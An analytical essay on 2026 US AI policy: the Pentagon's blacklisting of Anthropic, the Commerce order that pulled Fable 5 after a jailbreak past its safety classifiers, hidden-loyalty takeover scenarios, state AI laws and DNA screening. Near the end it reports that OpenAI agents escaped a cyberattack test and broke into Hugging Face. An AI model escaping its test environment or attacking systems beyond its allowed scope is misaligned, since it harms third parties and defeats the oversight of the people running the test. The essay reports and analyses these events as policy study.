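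Lin also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting. She set aside the Section 3252 designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

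The central question in the case was the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilful control, which need not involve bad intent. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model so as to deny its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

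Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the majority answered Anthropic's other arguments. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, rather than for its views on AI regulation. They also excused the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic received the department's evidence on 19 March and could answer it before Hegseth refused to reconsider in June.

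Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the Act covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department dislikes is certain to count as a risk. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label.

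Henderson's reading of the law is more convincing. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of them. The Act also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this safeguard has little force if, as the majority allowed, Hegseth can make "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

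The majority's practical worry is more reasonable than its definition. Testing a new version of Claude would probably reveal common refusals, but it could miss one that appears only in unusual situations, and a refusal in combat could get people killed. But the known failures are weak evidence of this danger. In the failure that government lawyers cited repeatedly, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the national security version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

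### Why the courts disagreed

The different definitions explain much of the split. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin also examined Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act and deferred more to the department on national security.

The wording of the laws cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, based largely on the same memo, so it is hard to see how one could have been retaliatory and the other not.

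On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

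For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude for everything else.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon or ban it, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. If suppliers set the limits, the rules of war would depend on which company won the contract. A company with sensible limits could change them under a new owner, and another could withhold help from an ally to protect its sales elsewhere. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

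Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's think tank is close to the Trump administration, but the concern is fair. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If he remembers correctly, officers might have had to call Anthropic for permission during an attack.

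Anthropic's case starts with a seller's freedom to refuse a sale. Sellers often attach conditions to their products, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. Amodei publicly accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also knows better than its customers where Claude fails. An engineer who believes a product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the sale is legal.

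A promise to obey the law also protects people only as far as the law does. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant. Those records were once too numerous for officials to read, but AI could turn them into a profile of almost everyone. Government lawyers decide what counts as lawful in most secret programmes, and courts seldom see their reasoning. The UnPopulist argues that Anthropic was doing the job of Congress, which had failed to set limits.

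Both arguments can be right as long as the government responds by buying from someone else. The need for elected officials to control the military justifies ending Anthropic's contract, but not forbidding a company that makes aircraft parts to use Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's order would have done. The demands came from the executive branch, and Congress had not voted for either of the disputed uses.

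Anthropic's position also has a democratic weakness, because Americans did not choose Amodei to decide how the government may watch them. Legislation would give them more lasting protection than one company's contract, which stopped protecting them when the department changed suppliers.

The dispute was at least public. Lin's order disclosed the emails, the memo and the gaps in the government's evidence. A Chinese supplier would probably have had to object in private.

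### Rival suppliers and the difficulty of replacing Claude

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted its terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apparently tried to save Anthropic's contract. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said that existing law and its own safeguards would still prevent mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It soon added clearer wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April 2026.

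A group of employees from rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic against the department. But their employers' contracts meant that Anthropic's refusal, like Google's in 2018, could not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to.

Replacing Claude took longer than signing new contracts. Claude was reportedly the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks at the start of the year, and the department tests each new model before using it there. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported on 25 September that a federal court ruling allowed the Pentagon "to continue to remove" Claude. That wording suggests the work was unfinished, although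 the department has published little about its progress.

Trade associations told Lin that their member contractors had to re-engineer products that contained Claude and had no guidance on work it had already helped to produce. But one Anthropic partner quickly switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A model used for general office work is probably easier to replace than one built into secret systems.

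The government also wanted a model it could not yet get elsewhere. In April, while the designation under the 2018 Act was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. These dealings also show the limits of the government's bargaining power, since applying the ban to Mythos meant giving up a product with no equal.

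Anthropic depended on the government too. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the ban, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Cotra on companies that could overpower states

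The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, so it could punish Anthropic. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who researches and forecasts AI progress, considers what might happen if one company's AI became so much better than the rest that no substitute existed. Cotra starts from the claim that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software companies already need it to find flaws before attackers do, and armies may need it against enemy drones.

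The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so their models are fairly interchangeable. Cotra thinks this could change if AI greatly accelerates AI research, because a lead of a few months would then represent much more progress. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that capability doubles every d months and that one company leads by L months. The leader's advantage is

2^(L/d)

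With a three-month lead, the leader would be about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubled every year, eight times as capable if it doubled every month, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks.

Cotra describes two ways such a company could threaten the state. It could train its AI to be loyal to the chief executive and then sell it to the armed forces and the police. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could challenge the American military.

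Her argument depends on very fast progress, which may not happen. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and even if a model designs better experiments, they still take time to run. Rivals can also hire the leading company's staff or distil its models. A company could prevent distillation by keeping its best model secret, but it would lose the sales that pay for its chips.

Secretly building an army would be harder still, because a company would also need the factories and soldiers that Bauschard mentions, and a government would probably notice it gathering them. Cyberattacks need far less equipment. Hidden loyalty in military AI is the more plausible danger, because the state would supply the weapons.

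For that plan to work, the company would have to train the loyalty into the model before delivery and hide it from the military's tests. The government told Lin that Anthropic could do something similar and "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Lin saw no sign that Anthropic would do so. But if such tampering is possible, any supplier could attempt it, including one that has accepted every contract term, so it makes sense to examine all suppliers' models.

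Cotra's scenario also assumes that the government does not act first. In 2026 it acted quickly, banning Anthropic in February and issuing an order in June that forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Linch, a reader of Cotra's, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, and that it would be dangerous in its own way because it would give the president control over what the models are trained to do. On the evidence so far, Linch is right that the government is the stronger side. That could change as governments depend more on AI, since a state cannot easily ban a system that defends its networks.

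Cotra is interested in two remedies, both of which would need an outside body to check compliance. One would require companies to sell to the public any model they use internally, which would stop a company from keeping a decisive advantage to itself. But it would also force companies to release dangerous models before defences were ready, whereas Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected partners so they could repair their software.

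The other remedy would require companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, and to set up internal controls that stop anyone from secretly changing that training. This would give more protection than the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, because the model could refuse an illegal order from an official as well as one from its maker. It would not address Anthropic's objection that surveillance law is out of date, and a model asked to help with a secret operation would often have to rely on the government's assurance that it was legal.

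## Washington's power to stop a model's release: the order of June 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned what the armed forces could do with a model they were buying. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly ruled out any licensing of new models.

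### The executive order of 2 June

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the FDA approves medicines.

Trump chose a milder design in his order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out and defend against cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The administration shelved that draft after White House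 officials and companies worried it would slow innovation.

Taking part is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute authorising it. Companies gain no legal protection by taking part, since the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

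*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still laid the foundation for a compulsory system by creating an official test of when a model becomes dangerous.

### Why everyone lost Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5, for the general public, had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem to seek or give help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got past them would usually still get nothing dangerous.

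Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, soon found a way past the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon told administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

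At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

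The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow fault.

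Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but that also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks.

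### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

On 26 June about 20 companies received the model. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this practice permanent because it kept the model from people who defend computer networks as well as from attackers. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for general release.

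### What counts as an export

Export law was written for things that cross a border, but Fable's parameters stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. Customers typed questions and received answers.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it needs a licence. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be treating as the export.

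| Possible export | Argument for controlling it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | They are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them, so a control would reach only foreign staff who handle them |
| Dangerous answers | Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattack | Lutnick's letter covered whole models and named no such item |
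| Any use of the running model | Foreigners gain its abilities without needing a copy | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service |

The order did the last of these, which has the weakest legal support. Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the rule covers only releases of the technology itself, and a Fable user never sees the model's parameters or source code.

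The government could reply that distillation makes access a slow release of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. It is hard to see why distillation should make every chat with Fable a controlled release if reverse engineering does not make a finished program one.

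The Commerce Department's earlier practice also weakens its legal case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

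One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is a poor basis for an order that applied to Canadians. China's draft controls of October 2026 would not require export licences for online use of its models.

Rozenshtein still thinks the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. His view is easiest to defend if Fable's safeguards did fail, because foreign users could then have obtained controlled information. The facts about the jailbreak were therefore decisive, but the government did not disclose them.

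### Reasons and review

Lutnick did not say in his letter what was wrong with Fable. Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of one possible jailbreak. The state, defence and energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that none of these departments had to approve an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

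The law may have required consultation between departments and public notice before the order. One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets officials control emerging technologies, and it provides for both steps before they identify such a technology. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that procedure. In their 12-question letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault, and who would decide when access could return.

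In his testimony, Kessler denied that a telephone call had prompted the order, which he said was based on an assessment of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had made that assessment, he referred them to another part of the department.

Courts have less power to review these orders than most federal agency decisions, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the law that normally lets people challenge arbitrary action by officials. A company can still argue that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and claimed, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left the judge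 little reason to rule on the export question.

Anthropic did not sue over Fable. It negotiated, and Fable returned in 19 days, whereas the company's lawsuit against the supply chain designations took more than five months to reach a first final ruling. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work better than litigation. That is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, no court will decide whether Washington has this power.

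### The security case

A good argument for letting officials act quickly is that a company can switch off a model in hours and restore it later, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic would lose money by withdrawing Fable, so the government had reason not to accept the company's word that the jailbreak was minor.

In the administration's account, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. By this account, the export order was a last resort. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but accepts that the public record supports the fear of foreign military intelligence services using such models.

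Anthropic, however, reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick could not have switched off. If the tests are right, the order took a useful tool from defenders without reducing what attackers could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it, either when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them.

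Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed four measures, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to make it useful
- how easily someone could find it

Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on at least the first two measures. A shared scale would require officials to say which measure worried them, though it would not settle every dispute.

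Some critics suspected a vendetta. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried more generally about models with these abilities, although they treated OpenAI more gently.

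### Why analysts call it licensing

In a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, an authority can attach conditions to that permission, and a company that goes ahead without it faces a penalty. By July 2026, American AI developers faced something close to all three. OpenAI waited for the government's approval. Anthropic had to change its safeguards and make promises before it could restore Fable. Kessler indicated the penalty when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, answering that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

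The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, therefore says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which describes the order of 2 June as the start of an involuntary approval system.

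"Licensing" is in one way too generous a term, because a company that applies for a normal licence can read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. Anthropic had voluntarily told the government about Fable in advance and let officials test its safeguards for weeks, but it still lost the model to a compulsory order three days after release.

The restrictions delayed American models only briefly compared with their lead over Chinese ones. Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks late, while the best Chinese models were several months behind. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. The second danger seems more serious, because a foreign bank that builds its software on an American model now knows that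 Washington can remove the model in an evening, and the bank can instead download a Chinese model that nobody can withdraw.

The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It imagines a president secretly naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor his family has invested in release its own. It has no evidence that either has happened, but neither would require a change in the rules, and the public might not find out.

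### What officials can learn for themselves

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced agreements with several more developers, according to the accounting firm EY. CAISI's staff tested the old and new safeguards on Fable, which Commerce had taken off the market, and Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong.

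These testers see a model only when its developer chooses to show it to them, after the developer has worked with it for months. In June, Anthropic promised to lend government evaluators its engineers and to give them computing power for their tests. This probably improves the testing, but it means the regulator borrows resources from the company it is checking. The evidence against Fable also came from a private company, Amazon.

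Officials depended on companies again in December, this time in cryptography, where governments have employed experts for a century. On 5 December 2026 the two leading developers published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secret. They had told the American government before the public. They did not name the methods or explain how to exploit the weaknesses, and they said that the newest American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

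Governments could check the discovery once they knew of it. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that it was real and concerned encryption methods now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the joint statement, the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The NSA may already have known of the weaknesses, since codebreaking is part of its job and it would be unlikely to disclose such knowledge.

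The two companies behaved responsibly by most standards. Publishing the methods would have helped criminals, and early warning gave governments time to protect their networks. Still, private employees decided whom to tell, when, and how much. The order of 2 June would not have required them to tell anyone, because it offers developers a way to share a model but imposes no duty to report a discovery. Telling the government first may also have given its spies a method of attack before other countries could defend themselves, and outsiders cannot check whether they used it.

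*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the same shift in everyday control. A government that cares about who uses a model, rather than who owns a copy, needs the developer to watch customers, judge their intentions and cut some of them off. Companies know better than officials how to do this, but they earn money from the customers they are supposed to police.

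### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, at the end of July, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

The government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms companies must accept to join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. On 30 October the White House's cyber office replied that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would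 release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office claimed exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency fears most. Hiding the framework's legal basis or the terms of participation is much harder to justify. Companies that have joined presumably know the terms, so the secrecy keeps them from competitors, customers, members of Congress and voters. The suit at least forced the government to list what it was withholding, and Protect Democracy can ask a judge to review the exemptions.

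### State laws and California's suit

American states have passed the open, general rules that Washington lacks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, beginning in 2028.

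These duties require companies to disclose information, but not to get a state's permission before releasing a model. They make it harder for companies to withhold what they know. The Illinois audits could help most, because an auditor can examine what a company chose to leave out of its own report. The laws may not last in their present form. According to the law firm Pillsbury, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft in June that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

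California has also gone to court, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after some of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The break-in happened in July, when the agents escaped an OpenAI test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The state claims that OpenAI should have foreseen it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

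A lawsuit comes after the damage, and this one may take years. But a judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, and the company can answer the accusations in public, which Anthropic could not properly do in June. Control over releases also would not address the danger in this case, because the agents attacked during a company's own test, with no customer involved.

### A licence, a public stake or less control

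Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a statutory power to block dangerous models a few days before Lutnick used an improvised power against his company. Amodei wanted outside experts to assess the risk first, and he wanted safeguards against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and Congress could overturn it.

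Such a law would have helped in June. Lutnick could still have acted on the first evening, but he would have had to state his reasons, and Anthropic could have shown a judge that smaller models did the same things. A licence has drawbacks that its supporters tend to play down. Large developers can afford lawyers and testers that small ones cannot, so Amodei's company might gain from the rules he proposes. The law would also need to keep up with a technology that changes every few months, and judges would have to decide whether limits on software that writes text violate the First Amendment.

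Public ownership is a different kind of remedy. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, which a national fund would distribute to adult citizens. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax and nobody sold any, the public's holding after ten years would be

1 − 1/1.025¹⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

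Citizens would share in the profits, but millions of small shareholders could not tell a company to hold back a model. The government could instead keep the shares, as it did in August 2025 when it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, in return for public funding. A stake with a board seat would give officials earlier knowledge of what a company's models can do, which is what they most lack. But it would also make the regulator an investor that loses money whenever it delays a release, a conflict of interest that already exists in China. A public stake is therefore a better way to distribute the wealth from AI than to decide who may stop a release.

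Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed this kind of control. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. If inventors must first prove that nothing will go wrong, he wrote, policy is based on the worst imaginable outcome, and society loses the benefits of new technologies and the lessons of small failures. He has also warned that established companies learn to use licensing against newcomers.

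The June order is a good example for Thierer, since officials withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a fault that may have been trivial. His argument is weaker for the rare model that could cause a disaster, because people cannot learn by trial and error from a mistake they cannot reverse. His own exception for serious harm would cover such a model, but someone would have to judge the evidence, and with AI much of it belongs to the company.

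The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, favours a form of minimal control in which developers would show CAISI their most novel models a few weeks before release, by agreement and without any new law. It warns that a later administration will use any official choke point, however well meant, as a political tool. The plan's weakness is that such a choke point already exists. Companies were sharing models with CAISI voluntarily when Lutnick sent his letter, and BIS still claims the power to send another. Even those who want the government to do less would need Congress to pass a law removing or limiting that power.

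## Biological safety checks that companies carry out

The Soviet Union needed dozens of secret institutes to develop biological weapons. Today a laboratory can order DNA from a company's website, and anyone with an account can ask an AI model about biology. Nearly all of these customers have good reasons, and governments rely partly on checks by DNA suppliers and AI companies to stop the few who do not.

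### Why the checks fall to companies

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, part of the State University of New York, built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA they had bought. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning. Four years later a Guardian reporter bought a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome by post, and the newspaper found that many suppliers did not always check their orders. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace American policy back to such episodes. (DNA and its relative RNA are both nucleic acids.)

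A second worry is that AI could help attackers engineer pathogens. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process. In a June 2026 open letter, researchers and the heads of leading AI companies warned of a "real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has held back would-be attackers will "meaningfully erode". Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted the warning in a letter to the White House science office.

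If knowledge gets easier to find, control over physical materials matters more. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) therefore treats DNA synthesis as the most important place to intervene, because a digital design harms nobody until someone turns it into physical material.

### How a DNA maker checks an order

A DNA maker that follows the industry's code checks both the customer and the order. The company confirms the customer's name, institution and address, and checks the name against government lists of banned buyers. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of DNA from dangerous microbes and toxins. If there is a match, a biologist reviews the order and may ask how the customer plans to use the DNA. The company then accepts or refuses the order, and it can report a suspicious one to the FBI.

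The company pays for these checks and recovers what it can through its prices. Some screening software is now free, including SecureDNA, which encrypts orders so that customers need not reveal their designs. But software cannot replace the expert who reviews a match, and that expert's time has become a larger share of the cost of an order as DNA has got cheaper. If reviews add an average of $2 to each order, that is 0.4 per cent of a $500 order but 4 per cent of a $50 one.

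A DNA supplier that skips safety checks on orders can charge less, deliver sooner and ask customers fewer questions. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) call this a free-rider problem, because careful companies bear the cost of a protection that depends on every supplier. They report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Others may check orders without advertising it, and the count gives small and large suppliers equal weight, so the share of DNA that goes unchecked is probably much smaller than these figures suggest.

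The industry nearly settled on a cheaper standard in 2009. A group founded by German companies had drafted a code that required human experts to examine matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed a fully automated check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences, which would have been faster but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers put their reputations ahead of the savings and withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose code requires human review.

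### The American rules

Like the scientists at Asilomar, the DNA makers wrote their own rules partly hoping to influence the government's. The US health department followed in 2010 with guidance that was also voluntary, but Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found most suppliers complied.

The Biden administration turned guidance into a condition of funding. A framework published in 2024 required scientists with federal life science grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed its rules, starting on 26 April 2025. Suppliers certified their own compliance, and Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for instance, is a single paragraph declaring that the company complies. The administration had told two agencies to develop standards and tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January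 2025.

On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they did not know which rules applied, and some thought even the older voluntary guidance had lapsed.

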